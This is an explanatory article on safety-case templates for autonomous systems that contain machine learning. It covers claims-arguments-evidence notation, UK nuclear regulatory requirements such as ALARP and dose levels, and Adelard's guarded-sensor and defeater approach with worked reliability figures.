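# Safety case templates for autonomous systems in high-consequence settings

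## What a safety case is and what nuclear sites require of one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. If the argument also covers other properties, such as security, engineers call it an assurance case. In the United Kingdom, operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms write safety cases, as do suppliers of military aircraft. Regulators or independent reviewers judge whether the argument holds. More recently, developers of autonomous systems (robots and vehicles that choose some of their own actions) have started writing them too. Several groups have published generic arguments for autonomous systems that contain machine learning, and some of the worked examples concern robots on UK nuclear sites.

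A widely used definition of a safety case comes from Adelard, a London consultancy that specialises in such arguments. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, defines a safety case as documentation that offers "a convincing and valid argument that a system is adequately safe", for one application in one environment. The restriction matters because a component's safety depends on how it is used. A brake that is good enough for a luggage trolley would be dangerous on a train. The brake's maker can show only that it meets its published specification, and whoever builds it into a larger machine has to argue that it is safe there.

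A developer can make the argument by stating claims about the system's behaviour and supporting each one, by showing compliance with an accepted standard, or by showing that the known weaknesses of such systems cause no problems in this application. Most real justifications combine these approaches. Bishop and colleagues think that standards work well where a technology changes slowly and the rules draw on long experience. Where a technology changes fast, they prefer explicit claims, because a developer can then meet the same goal in a new way. Machine learning is plainly a fast-changing technology.

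### Claims, arguments and evidence

An invented example is a battery-powered cart that carries laundry along one hospital corridor with no driver. A very small safety case for it might have seven parts, or nodes. The last two columns of the table give each node's name in the two common notations, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

| Node | Content | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
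| C1 | The cart is acceptably safe to carry laundry along the ground-floor corridor at up to 1 metre per second | Claim | Goal |
| A1 | C1 holds if the cart's designers have controlled each serious hazard | Argument | Strategy |
| W1 | There are only two serious hazards: hitting a person and falling down the stairs | Side claim | Justification |
| C2 | The cart stops before it hits a person | Claim | Goal |
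| E1 | Records of 400 stopping tests with dummies | Evidence | Solution |
| C3 | The cart cannot reach the stairs | Claim | Goal |
| E2 | Inspection report on a steel barrier at the top of the stairs | Evidence | Solution |

C1 is the claim the hospital cares about. A1 is the reasoning that leads from C2 and C3 to C1, and W1 is a side claim that justifies this step. W1 is also the weakest part of the case. If the battery can catch fire, C1 may be false even if C2 and C3 are both true. Assurance engineers call this doubt a defeater once a reviewer adds it to the case. The evidence can also be challenged, since 400 tests on a dry floor provide little information about performance on a wet one.

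Adelard developed CAE from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue in law, science and ordinary life. In his scheme, a claim rests on grounds, which are the particular facts. A warrant is the general rule that justifies inferring the claim from the grounds, and backing is the reason to trust the warrant. Bishop and colleagues map evidence onto grounds and treat a CAE argument as warrant and backing together. GSN, which came out of the University of York, draws on the same ideas. Its users draw goals as rectangles, strategies as parallelograms and solutions as circles. Arrows run down from a goal to its support, whereas in CAE they usually run up from evidence to claim. GSN also has a separate node for context, such as the corridor and the speed limit in C1, which a CAE author often writes into the claim itself.

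A GSN justification corresponds closely, but not exactly, to a CAE side claim. A justification normally only states the reason for a step, whereas a side claim can have its own evidence, which W1 badly needs. Side claims were a later refinement of CAE, introduced as part of the "CAE blocks" that Adelard's templates for autonomous systems rely on.

Neither notation determines how strong an argument is. Bishop and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument: deterministic arguments, which apply fixed rules to give a yes or a no; probabilistic arguments, which give a number; and qualitative arguments, which rely on things like staff experience or compliance with a quality system. Other things being equal, they prefer them in that order. The steel barrier supports a nearly deterministic argument and the stopping tests a probabilistic one. A certificate for the cart maker's quality system would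 support a qualitative one.

### Templates, frameworks, mock cases and instances

Writers on autonomous systems use "safety case" for several different things. A template is a generic argument with blanks to fill in. It starts with a claim such as "[system] is acceptably safe to do [task] in [place]", followed by the sub-claims that such a system will usually need. A framework is the broader scheme an organisation uses to build and judge its cases. It covers the main topics, the ways of gathering evidence and the rules for review, and it may include a template. A mock case is an argument for a hypothetical or unfinished system, written to start a discussion. An instance is a case for one actual system, with that system's own hazards and evidence, and is the only one of these that can justify putting a system into operation.

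In practice, people use the terms "safety case" and "framework" loosely. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) describes an argument for a hypothetical robot as both, and the published file has "strawman" in its title. Several of the argument's nodes are placeholders because the robot does not exist and so has no test records. The argument is a useful mock case, but a reader who mistook it for a safety case for a real robot would assume that the missing evidence had been gathered.

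### Why autonomy and machine learning strain the older form

Safety cases developed around machines whose designers could write down what the machine should do and then check that it did. This is possible for the cart's brake but much harder for "detect a person", because no one has a complete written description of how people look to a camera, including wheelchair users, children, and a porter half hidden behind a bed. Developers instead specify the task largely by example, so testers have no list of requirements to test against.

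The behaviour of a machine-learning component also comes from data rather than from code that an engineer can read. An image classifier is a short program that uses a very large table of numbers, and inspecting the program will not reveal which people it misses. The evidence therefore relies more on the training data and statistical tests, and the tests support a claim only for conditions like those in the test set.

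Older cases often also rely on an operator to notice when the automatic control fails and take over. An autonomous system may have no operator, or only a distant supervisor who looks after several machines. In the draft of its new *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain, expects designers to allow for the time and information that people need before they can take manual control. A case that relies on a supervisor has to show that the supervisor will have both.

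A developer may retrain a classifier every few weeks, and each retraining can change its behaviour across all inputs, so old test results describe a version no longer in use. Nuclear practice is slower. ONR's *Safety cases*, the regulator's current guide, sets ten years as the normal maximum between full reviews of a case, and licensees handle changes in between through formal modification procedures. The draft principles would also bar any easy way to alter a safety system's logic or data outside secured maintenance, which, read literally, excludes a safety system that keeps learning in service.

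### What UK law requires

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 prohibits anyone from operating a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR. Condition 23 of the standard licence requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 also requires every employer to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Both requirements are goal-setting, meaning that Parliament or the regulator sets the outcome, and the dutyholder (the organisation legally responsible for safety) works out how to achieve it and has to persuade others that it has. A more prescriptive regime, such as that of the United States, puts more detail into rules, and applicants show that they comply with listed design criteria. Applicants therefore have less freedom to argue for an unusual design, but also less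 work to do in deciding what an adequate argument would be.

In June 2026 ONR replaced NS-TAST-GD-051, the safety case guide that most published work on nuclear robots refers to, with a new guide, TAG-001. The old guide was last issued as *The purpose, scope, and content of safety cases* (2022). ONR made the change after a government taskforce called for simpler safety cases, and gives its reasons in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). ONR is also revising its assessment principles, which date from 2014. It consulted on the draft from July to September and, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), expected to publish the final version in December 2026.

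The rewritten guidance keeps the core expectation that a reader must be able to follow a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. In the current guide, ONR tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation, so a licensee may use CAE, GSN or plain prose. The case must identify the faults and hazards, the functions that keep people safe, and the equipment or people that deliver those functions. It must also openly state its own weak points and provide instructions that staff can carry out, such as operating limits, maintenance schedules, training and emergency plans. For a robot, these might include a top speed, a boundary it may not cross, and a monthly test of its emergency stop.

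### ALARP and tolerable risk

Engineers call the duty in the 1974 Act ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". A dutyholder must keep reducing risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Because the disproportion must be gross, a measure that costs somewhat more than it saves is still compulsory.

Dutyholders seldom do this calculation explicitly. ONR's *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a set of slides for a workshop on nuclear robotics, explains that they normally show ALARP by following relevant good practice, meaning the established methods and standards for that kind of equipment. The older guide also expects the case to record which options the dutyholder considered and why it rejected each one. ONR lists ALARP arguments added after the decision among the common faults. Relying on good practice is hard for machine learning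 because there is little established nuclear practice to follow. The comparison of options may still favour a robot if the alternative is sending a person into a radiation field. Anderson and Dennis would even weigh a prototype's long-term benefits against its immediate drawbacks.

Numerical limits set the boundaries for the ALARP judgement. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 per year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in 1,000,000 per year is broadly acceptable for either. A risk in between is tolerable provided that it is also ALARP. In its draft principles, ONR calls the upper boundary the basic safety level and the lower one the regulatory focus level, below which inspectors should not press for more. The lower boundary used to be called the "basic safety objective", which encouraged people to treat it as a target. Some licensees claimed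 that a design was ALARP because it met the numbers. ONR considers this a plain mistake because the legal duty applies whether or not a design meets them.

These boundaries may change. The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argued that government, rather than individual regulators, should define what risk is tolerable. In March 2026 ministers told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would examine how the nuclear industry and its regulators interpret the framework. In its consultation document for the new principles, ONR (2026) says it will update its figures once the panel has reported.

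### Dose levels

A risk of death per year is an awkward thing to calculate for a single fault, so safety cases mostly work with radiation dose. The unit is the millisievert (mSv); the legal limit for a radiation worker is 20 mSv in a year. The draft principles contain these levels for the dose that one person could receive from a fault:

| How often the initiating fault occurs | Person on site | Person off site |
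|---|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Once in 1,000 to once in 10,000 years | 200 mSv | 10 mSv |
| Once in 10,000 to once in 100,000 years | 500 mSv | 100 mSv |
| Regulatory focus level, at any of these frequencies | 0.5 mSv | 0.1 mSv |

The first three rows are basic safety levels, and dutyholders use them twice. They first estimate the dose as if no protection worked. If it exceeds the level for that frequency, the fault needs design basis analysis, a deliberately pessimistic study that assumes, among other things, the worst single failure in the protective equipment. They then estimate the dose with the protection working and compare it with the same table. The focus levels in the last row are looser than in the 2014 edition, which set them at 0.1 mSv on site and 0.01 mSv off site.

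If a robot arm might knock over a container once in 200 years and give a nearby worker 5 mSv, the fault does not need design basis analysis, because the dose is under 20 mSv. The dose is well over 0.5 mSv, however, so the dutyholder must still show that the risk is ALARP, perhaps by ordinary good engineering. The same accident would need the full analysis if the dose were 50 mSv. The draft separately sets basic safety levels for the predicted frequency of any single accident to someone on site. The level is once in ten years for doses of 2 to 20 mSv and once in 10,000 years for doses above 2,000 mSv. ONR wants the depth of a case to match the size of the hazard, so a robot that can do little radiological harm needs a much lighter case than a reactor.

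### Defence in depth, safety functions and integrity levels

Nuclear designers arrange protection in five levels, as independent of each other as they can make them, so that safety does not depend on a single barrier. Conservative design prevents faults; control and alarm systems catch abnormal operation early; safety systems deal with the faults that the designers foresaw; further measures contain severe accidents; and emergency teams limit the harm from a release. Within these levels, ONR prefers passive protection, such as a shielding wall, followed by equipment that starts automatically, then equipment that someone must switch on, and finally rules and procedures. Anderson and Dennis observe that most of the design effort for robots goes into preventing the unwanted event, and that the later barriers usually lie outside the robot.

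A safety function is an action that must work to prevent or limit a hazard, for example "stop the crane before it strikes the wall". The dutyholder categorises each function by its importance: A for a principal role in nuclear safety, B for a significant contribution, and C for the rest. The equipment that delivers the function then gets a class, which depends on the category and on how much the function relies on that equipment. The class sets the required quality of design, manufacture, testing and maintenance. It also sets the maximum probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the equipment fails when needed.

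Outside the nuclear industry, engineers more often use safety integrity levels (SILs), from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. SILs run from 1, the least demanding, to 4, the most demanding, which is the reverse of the order for nuclear classes. The table compares the class figures in ONR's workshop slides with the SIL bands for equipment that is only occasionally called on to act.

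| Class | Role of the equipment | Probability of failure on demand | SIL with the same band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principal means for a category A function | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | SIL 4 (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴) and SIL 3 (10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³) |
| 2 | Significant means for category A, or principal means for category B | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | SIL 2 |
| 3 | Any lesser contribution | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | SIL 1 |

The match is only numerical. In its guidance, ONR prefers the term "safety integrity" to "reliability" because "safety integrity" covers robustness and freedom from design errors as well as the rate at which parts wear out.

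ONR's workshop slides work through a simplified case. A crane lifts old radioactive waste out of a silo in which hydrogen can build up. If the grab digs a crater, a lot of hydrogen may escape suddenly and ignite. Preventing this is a category A function with three lines of protection. Passive ventilation is the principal means and so is Class 1. Argon gas, which keeps the atmosphere inert, is Class 2. The most complex of the three, a programmable device that limits how deep the grab can go, carries only a Class 3 claim, which allows up to one failure in ten demands. If the lines were independent and each only just met its class, all three would fail together about once in a million demands (10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹). This multiplication is not valid if one cause, such as a loss of power, can disable two of them. But the example shows how software can be part of a very important safety function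 while very little depends on it.

### The two legs for software

Even a Class 3 claim for software needs support, and wear-and-tear statistics cannot provide it because software fails from mistakes that were in it from the start. Two copies of a program also share the same mistakes. ONR's established answer is an argument with two "legs".

Production excellence concerns how the supplier made the system. The dutyholder shows that the developers followed current standards, worked under a modern quality system and tested every function against the specification. For independent confidence building measures, a team separate from the supplier examines the final software, for instance by static analysis, which searches the code for faults without running it. The team also checks the development process and assesses the tests. For the silo's depth limiter, ONR suggested a traceable development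 record as evidence of production excellence, and static analysis, fresh tests and a study of how the hardware can fail as independent measures. The 2026 draft covers both ideas more briefly under programmable safety systems, and lets the extent of independent assessment vary with the integrity claim.

Statistical testing, one of the independent measures, shows why the class matters so much. If a device fails on each demand with probability *p*, the probability that it handles *n* independent demands without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 0.1, testers need 29 consecutive demands without a failure. They need 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. The test demands must also resemble the real ones, and any change to the software casts doubt on the earlier results.

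A machine-learning component is hard to justify under either leg. Testing every function requires a list of them, and static analysis examines a neural network's code but not its learned parameters. Anderson and Dennis judge that placing a safety claim on an image classifier is not currently feasible. Under the draft principles, a dutyholder that cannot demonstrate the reliability of one system may add a different one and claim less reliability for each. In robotics, the added system is often a guard, a simple, separate device that detects danger and forces the machine into a safe state. The safety claim then rests on a part that engineers can specify and test completely, but a robot that stops at every obstacle loses some of the benefit of its autonomy.

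## The Adelard templates for autonomous systems with machine learning

Adelard's templates centre on a guard and were written for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the UK Ministry of Defence. In the 135-page report *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a sensor with guards around it, the machine-learning component inside that sensor, and changes to the system after it enters service. They had in mind a surveillance drone and a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass. Both have only passive defences such as armour plating, so military need and safety rarely conflict. They call these uses "rather modest" and say the choice reflects how hard it was to justify the safety of machine learning.

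### Five kinds of argument step

The templates use CAE notation but allow only five kinds of argument step, or "blocks", which Adelard derived from a study of real safety cases. The table shows how each block might appear in the safety case for the hospital laundry cart.

| Block | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Splits "the cart is safe" into one claim for each hazard |
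| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | Argues from the prototype's brakes to the brakes on the production model |
| Concretion | Gives a vague term a precise meaning | Turns "stops in time" into "stops within 0.5 metres from 1 metre per second" |
| Calculation or proof | Works out one value from others | Gets a stopping distance of 0.25 metres from a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared |
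| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim directly to evidence | Cites test records for "the cart stopped short of the dummy in all 400 tests" |

Each block has room for a side claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) explain why in *Assurance 2.0*, a paper on the underlying method. They observe that many steps in ordinary safety cases are inductive, meaning that the sub-claims make the main claim likely without guaranteeing it. They want steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the main claim must be true if the sub-claims and the side claim are. In the laundry cart's case, the side claim W1, that there are only two serious hazards, makes the main step deductive. W1 doesn't reduce the doubt about missing hazards, but a reviewer can now see where that doubt is.

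Bloomfield and colleagues often leave the side claims out of their diagrams to save space, and warn that a real case would need them. Users of the templates therefore have to write many of the side claims, which are the harder part of each argument.

### Defeaters

The templates distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a report that the cart hit a porter last week. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the fact that all 400 stopping tests took place on a dry floor. The claim may still be true. Eliminative argumentation, a related method that builds confidence by removing doubts one at a time, has a third category for unreliable evidence, as *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains. Bloomfield and Rushby instead count weak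 evidence as a form of undercutting.

They also suggest a way to find it, which is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure of the difference, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the cart stops in time on any floor, wet or dry. A reviewer might put the chance of 400 successes on a dry floor at 0.98 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, because a cart that skids on water would still do well in the dry. The measure is then 0.03 / 1.93, or about 0.016, so the tests are almost worthless as evidence for this claim. If the tests had included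 wet floors, the second figure might drop to 0.05 and the measure would rise to 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting in numbers. They think that rough judgements such as "low" and "high" are enough to expose evidence that people would have seen anyway.

Adelard collected defeaters for the templates at two workshops in June and July 2020, with staff from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and outside experts from the United States and Germany. The 2021 report lists the defeaters in tables with possible answers. The user of a template adds the relevant defeaters to the diagram and works on the case until each has an answer. An answer may be new evidence, a narrower claim, a change to the machine or a reasoned judgement that the doubt is small. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that an answer often reduces a doubt without removing it.

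### The top-level argument

The claim at the top is that the system is acceptably safe. In UK defence this means that the responsible people can sign off its safety requirements as adequately met, which typically involves showing that the risk is tolerable and ALARP. Nobody can test for "acceptably safe" directly, so the first step is a substitution, from being safe to meeting a set of requirements. The case then depends on three claims:

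1. The requirements capture all the behaviour needed for safety.
2. The system meets the requirements when it enters service.
3. The system will continue to meet them.

A dangerous machine can satisfy the second and third claims if the first is false. UK defence projects often divide their safety cases into three parts similar to these claims, and participants in a 2023 trial with UK nuclear regulators reused the same top-level argument. That argument is not specific to autonomous systems. Bloomfield and colleagues find the difficulty at lower levels of the safety case, in vague requirements, weak evidence about the design, the absence of a human operator, and software that changes faster than reviewers can approve it.

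### Requirements

The requirements template expands the first of these claims. Its user has to show that the requirements are well-defined (clear, consistent, feasible and testable), complete (addressing every identified hazard and the relevant law, policy and standards) and valid (a system that meets them poses a risk that is tolerable and ALARP). Requirements can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, "The vehicle shall stop within 10 metres of a red flag" is clear but does not protect a pedestrian who has no flag.

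In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but with a neural network, only to the whole network or a large body of training data. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore treat the training data as the component's detailed requirements and apply the template to the data. Labels must be correct, with each box drawn closely around its car, and the examples must include situations in which an error could contribute to a hazard. The developer must also set performance thresholds that are meaningful in terms of risk, which takes expertise in both machine learning and risk management.

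Treating data as requirements gives reviewers something definite to inspect, but it loses some of the generality of a written requirement, since "detect every pedestrian" also covers people who are not in the data set. A developer can trace a group of difficult images to a hazard and show that the component handles them, but this does not show that it handles every similar case.

The proposed evidence consists of review minutes, risk assessments, simulation results, an analysis of which safety measures are practicable, a matrix that links each hazard to the requirements that address it, and a similar matrix for standards. The standards matrix is weaker evidence than it looks, because few standards for autonomous systems existed in 2021 and most of those had seen little practical use. A project could comply with all of them and still miss something important.

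One defeater in the table is the lack of traceability. The suggested responses are to test the affected requirement more, repeat those tests after each change, and narrow the requirement so that it states what the component can and cannot detect. Another defeater is that the team may find no practicable design measure to control the risk from machine learning. The options are then guards, more operator control, limited early deployment and, finally, not deploying the system. It is good that the last option is included, because a template with an easy answer to every doubt could only lead to approval.

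### Hazard analysis

A set of requirements can be complete only if the team has found the hazards, so the next template covers the hazard analysis. Its key claim is that the analysis is complete and valid. Bloomfield and colleagues support this claim by examining the analysis's inputs (suitable risk criteria, a suitable method and qualified people) and its outputs (all relevant accident scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls).

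Removing the driver may leave fewer people near the machine, so some physical dangers become less frequent. But many traditional safety measures are instructions to an operator, and these no longer help. Risk criteria also become harder to apply. A risk matrix may define a "remote" failure as one with a likelihood of 10⁻⁵ in a year, whereas the developer of a classifier knows its error rate on a collection of images. To convert that error rate into a yearly likelihood of failure, the analyst needs to know how often the vehicle meets each kind of scene and which errors are dangerous, such as mistaking a child for a shadow, rather than usually harmless, such as mistaking a van for a lorry.

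The evidence includes approved risk matrices, minutes of reviews, analyses of causes and consequences, simulation results and incident reports. One defeater is that the likelihood of a machine-learning failure can be hard to quantify, in which case the analyst can assume the worst case or gain experience through a limited deployment. Another is that simulators may be unrealistic or contain faults. Benchmarking the simulators and having people review their output addresses this.

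Five of the answers in this template's table of ten defeaters rely on suitably qualified and experienced people, but one of the defeaters is that such people are hard to find. If a project can't recruit specialists in both safety and machine learning, all five answers become weaker.

### The guarded sensor

Bloomfield and colleagues judged that sensors built on machine learning often did not perform well enough to support a safety claim alone. Their main remedy is to surround the sensor with simpler equipment. In their example, a camera and a classifier detect objects for the vehicle. Separate guards check for signs that the classifier has failed or is working outside its intended conditions, and a recovery function acts when a guard detects a problem. They adapted this layout from an ASTM International standard for unmanned aircraft and note that nuclear power plants and financial exchanges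 use similar protection.

The key claim is that the sensor subsystem has the safety property the vehicle needs. Three claims support it, covering the sensor's own performance, the guards' ability to detect danger, and recovery. A side claim is that these three together are enough. The paper calls this structure unremarkable and says that the real reasoning has to go into the side claim.

The designer must first find a set of conditions and behaviours, called an operational envelope, that is safe, leaves the vehicle useful, and is easier to describe and check than the classifier. For a drone, part of the envelope could be flying only in daylight and above 50 metres, because a light sensor and an altimeter can check those conditions. An envelope that required the classifier to recognise everything correctly would not work, because the guard would need a better classifier than the one it was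 guarding. The guard must also detect that the vehicle is leaving the envelope in time for the recovery function to act.

#### Environment guards

An environment guard checks whether the developers trained the sensor for the current conditions. Gross differences are fairly easy to detect. For example, a photocell can show that it is too dark to fly, and engineers can test a photocell thoroughly on a bench. Subtle differences, such as an unfamiliar kind of street or an unusual mixture of weather and light, may show up only in a combination of inputs.

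Bloomfield and colleagues discuss a method for training a neural network to output a confidence value *c*, between 0 and 1, alongside each prediction *P*. The training program mixes the prediction with the true answer *T* to get *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*, and scores the mixture. If the true value is 1, the prediction is 0.2 and the confidence is 0.5, the mixture is 0.6, which scores better than 0.2 would. Lower confidence adds more of the true answer to the mixture but also carries a penalty, so training favours a network that outputs low confidence mainly where its prediction is likely to be wrong.

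Engineers can use the resulting value to identify unfamiliar inputs, but it is not a probability, so a confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine predictions in ten are right. They have to run tests to find a safe threshold and repeat them whenever the network changes.

#### Health guards

Health guards monitor the machine-learning component itself for signs of stress. The main example is attribution-based confidence, which measures how stable a prediction is. The guard first estimates how much each feature of an input, such as a patch of an image, contributed to the result. It then makes many altered copies, changing influential features more often than unimportant ones, and runs the classifier on each copy. If the classifier still labels 170 of 200 altered images "pedestrian", the confidence is 0.85.

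This method does not depend on the classifier's internal design, so it can still be used after a model update. It cannot replace an environment guard, however, because a classifier's output can be stable but wrong. If the training data included no mobility scooters, the classifier might label every altered picture of one as a motorcycle.

#### Behaviour guards

A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against known limits. It might reject an impossible sensor reading or enforce a lower top speed in rain. Such limits are easier to write for a whole vehicle than for a classifier, whose output can change sharply after a tiny change in the image. The guard does not detect a jump from one permitted value to another, even though the jump suggests that the classifier is unreliable.

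Over a longer period, the same kind of monitoring can reveal gradual problems. A classifier that reports far fewer cyclists than it did last year may have become out of date, or the vehicle may have moved to streets with fewer cyclists, so someone has to investigate the cause.

#### Recovery actions

When a guard detects a problem, the vehicle might briefly override its steering, slow down, stop, or abandon the task and return to its starting point. If all the sensors fail, it needs a strategy that works with "eyes closed", which for a ground vehicle could simply mean slowing down and stopping.

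Bloomfield and colleagues assume conventional software for recovery and leave this branch of the argument undeveloped, because engineers already know how to justify such software. That is reasonable if recovery only means braking. But a recovery function that steers around an obstacle needs information about what is in the vehicle's new path, and may depend on the sensor that has failed. Stopping isn't always an option either, since a fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air. Each project therefore has to argue for its own choice of safe state.

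An overcautious guard is dangerous as well as annoying, because a vehicle that brakes hard for no reason may cause the car behind to hit it. The table of defeaters includes guards that are too sensitive or not sensitive enough, and recommends analysing false alarms against missed dangers across the whole system.

#### Why the guards contain no machine learning

The argument requires more confidence in the guards than in the sensor. If a guard used machine learning, its behaviour might become impossible to verify, and the developer would face the same problem with the guard as with the sensor. The templates' example therefore uses machine learning only in the sensor.

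The templates don't fully keep to this rule. The learned confidence value suggested for detecting subtle changes in the environment is itself the output of a neural network. Attribution-based confidence can run in conventional code, but it has to query the classifier hundreds of times. According to the templates, confidence computed as part of the prediction would probably not be diverse enough to serve as a monitor by itself, and their table of defeaters includes machine-learning guards that nobody can fully verify. The separation is clean for photocells, speed limits and other simple checks, but much less so for the subtle failures that make the classifier hard to trust.

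#### Common-cause failure

A guard adds little if it fails in the same situations as the sensor. These common-cause failures can occur when the two share a camera feed, a power supply or a GPS signal, or when both perform poorly in fog. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the guard a different type of input (functional diversity) and running it on a separate computer (architectural diversity). For example, a laser rangefinder might check distances that the vehicle estimates from stereo cameras. If some dependence remains, the developer should state how much and allow for it when assessing confidence.

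Other proposed evidence for the guards includes design documents, bench tests, simulation and trials. Tests for a statistical guard may need more varied data than tests for the classifier, because the guard is meant to detect what the classifier's developers did not expect.

### Five sensors and a majority vote

Where a single guarded sensor isn't good enough, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the vehicle keep a model of its surroundings and compare it with the output of several sensors. If one camera's output conflicts with everything else, the camera is probably wrong, but if most of the sensors' outputs differ from the model, something in the world has probably changed.

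To show the benefit, they imagine five independent sensors, each with a precision and a recall of 0.9. Recall is the share of real objects that a sensor detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. By their figures, a majority vote has a precision and a recall of 0.991. The result for recall follows from adding the chances that exactly three, four or five sensors detect an object:

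10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905 = 0.9914

The vote therefore misses about 9 objects in 1,000, compared with 100 for each sensor. Precision depends on how often there is something to detect, so the vote reaches a precision of 0.991 only if objects are present in half of the cases.

Independence matters much more. Suppose that all five sensors miss certain objects, perhaps because none of the training sets included them, and that the remaining misses are independent. Each sensor still misses 100 objects in 1,000 overall.

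| Objects in 1,000 that all five sensors miss together | Objects in 1,000 that the majority vote misses | Recall of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 16.5 | 0.984 |
| 20 | 24.7 | 0.975 |
| 50 | 51.3 | 0.949 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.900 |

Even if the sensors have only a tenth of their misses in common, the vote misses almost twice as many objects as before. Extra sensors of the same kind would not help much, because no vote can recover the 10 objects that every sensor misses.

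Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this danger and ask for evidence about possible shared causes. They worry less about rain because they think it would produce inconsistent errors that the vehicle could identify. That may be too optimistic, because rain can make all the sensors less reliable at the same time. Suppose it rains for a fifth of the time, and each sensor has a recall of 0.6 in the rain and 0.975 in the dry, so the average is still 0.9. Even if the sensors fail independently in each kind of weather, the majority misses about 32 per cent of objects in the rain. Over all weather it misses about 64 in 1,000, more than seven times the original figure.

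An appendix to the 2021 report contains a real warning of this kind, about repeated observations by one system. A pedestrian tracker with a recall of 0.756 missed about 24 per cent of individual appearances. If the misses had been independent from one video frame to the next, the tracker should rarely have lost anyone for long. Yet 21.9 per cent of the people it was supposed to follow were "mostly lost". The report suggests that the tracker may have missed the same people repeatedly, which casts doubt on any claim that more frames will solve the problem.

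### The machine-learning sensor

The sensor template starts with a deliberately abstract claim, "Sensor has property P". For a camera that recognises objects, P might be a minimum recall for pedestrians within 50 metres. Conventional engineering covers problems such as heat, humidity and hardware failure, so the rest of the argument is about the machine-learned component.

One branch of the argument concerns how the developers made the component. They should show that the algorithm suits the task, that the data is sufficient, varied and correctly labelled, that competent people followed a defined training process, and that the software tools are trustworthy. The other branch concerns trials. A side claim justifies combining the two, which Bloomfield and colleagues call extremely important and technically challenging. They point to statistical methods that start from cautious confidence in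 the development process and update it with trial results. These methods can support numerical reliability claims, which the 2023 nuclear trial also considered.

The trials range from pure simulation to public roads. In simulation, testers can create accidents safely and repeat them exactly, but the images may be unrealistic. Running the real computer with simulated scenes gives more confidence in the hardware. A test track adds real light, bumps and wet surfaces at low risk to outsiders. Real-world trials include unplanned events, but testers have little control and often can't reproduce a failure.

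One defeater is that the trials may miss critical situations and rare cases. The developer can address this by recreating known incidents and studying which test cases are difficult. The table lists no real mitigation for some other defeaters. For example, performance measures for machine learning are hard to compare and combine, and the entry under possible mitigations is "Further research". A user can copy this part of the template into a safety case, but the most important inference would still be missing.

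The figures collected in the paper show how wide the gap was. The best detector on COCO, a standard collection of everyday images, scored 0.588 on the usual accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect. YOLO, another detector, found at most 88.9 per cent of traffic lights in one study. In another, a similar system scored 0.85 on German images but only 0.51 on American and 0.55 on Brazilian ones. When its developers added GPS and a map of where to expect traffic lights, it identified 96 per cent of red lights within 100 metres.

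Those scores are too old to show what a current detector can do. The variation between countries still matters for a safety case, because a good score in one country is poor evidence of performance in another. The improvement from the map, which came from information outside the classifier, also still matters. But the map adds a new dependency, because the operator must keep it up to date.

Adelard was equally cautious about whole vehicles. Its example claim was that a vehicle would have at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. This was based on 110 disengagements (occasions when the automatic system or the human driver ended automatic driving) in 1.4 million miles. Adelard put the crash rate for ordinary American cars at about 2 per million miles in one place and 4.7 in another. The evidence was therefore far too weak to show that the automated car was as safe as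 a human driver, though it did not show that the car was less safe. Most disengagements would not have led to a crash, and manufacturers differed in what they reported.

### Changes after deployment

The last template supports the claim that the system will remain safe. Bloomfield and colleagues base it on IEC 62853, an international standard for systems that keep changing. The user must show that the people involved have agreed on suitable changes, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the organisation has the procedures to manage change.

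The changes may come from outside. A town may open a cycle lane, other drivers may learn that the vehicle always gives way and start to exploit it, or a new law may require different records. Some problems, such as a failed component or a cyberattack, need an immediate response, whereas a change in regulation may take years. Under the templates, the operator should also compare the risk of an update with the risk of leaving a known fault in place.

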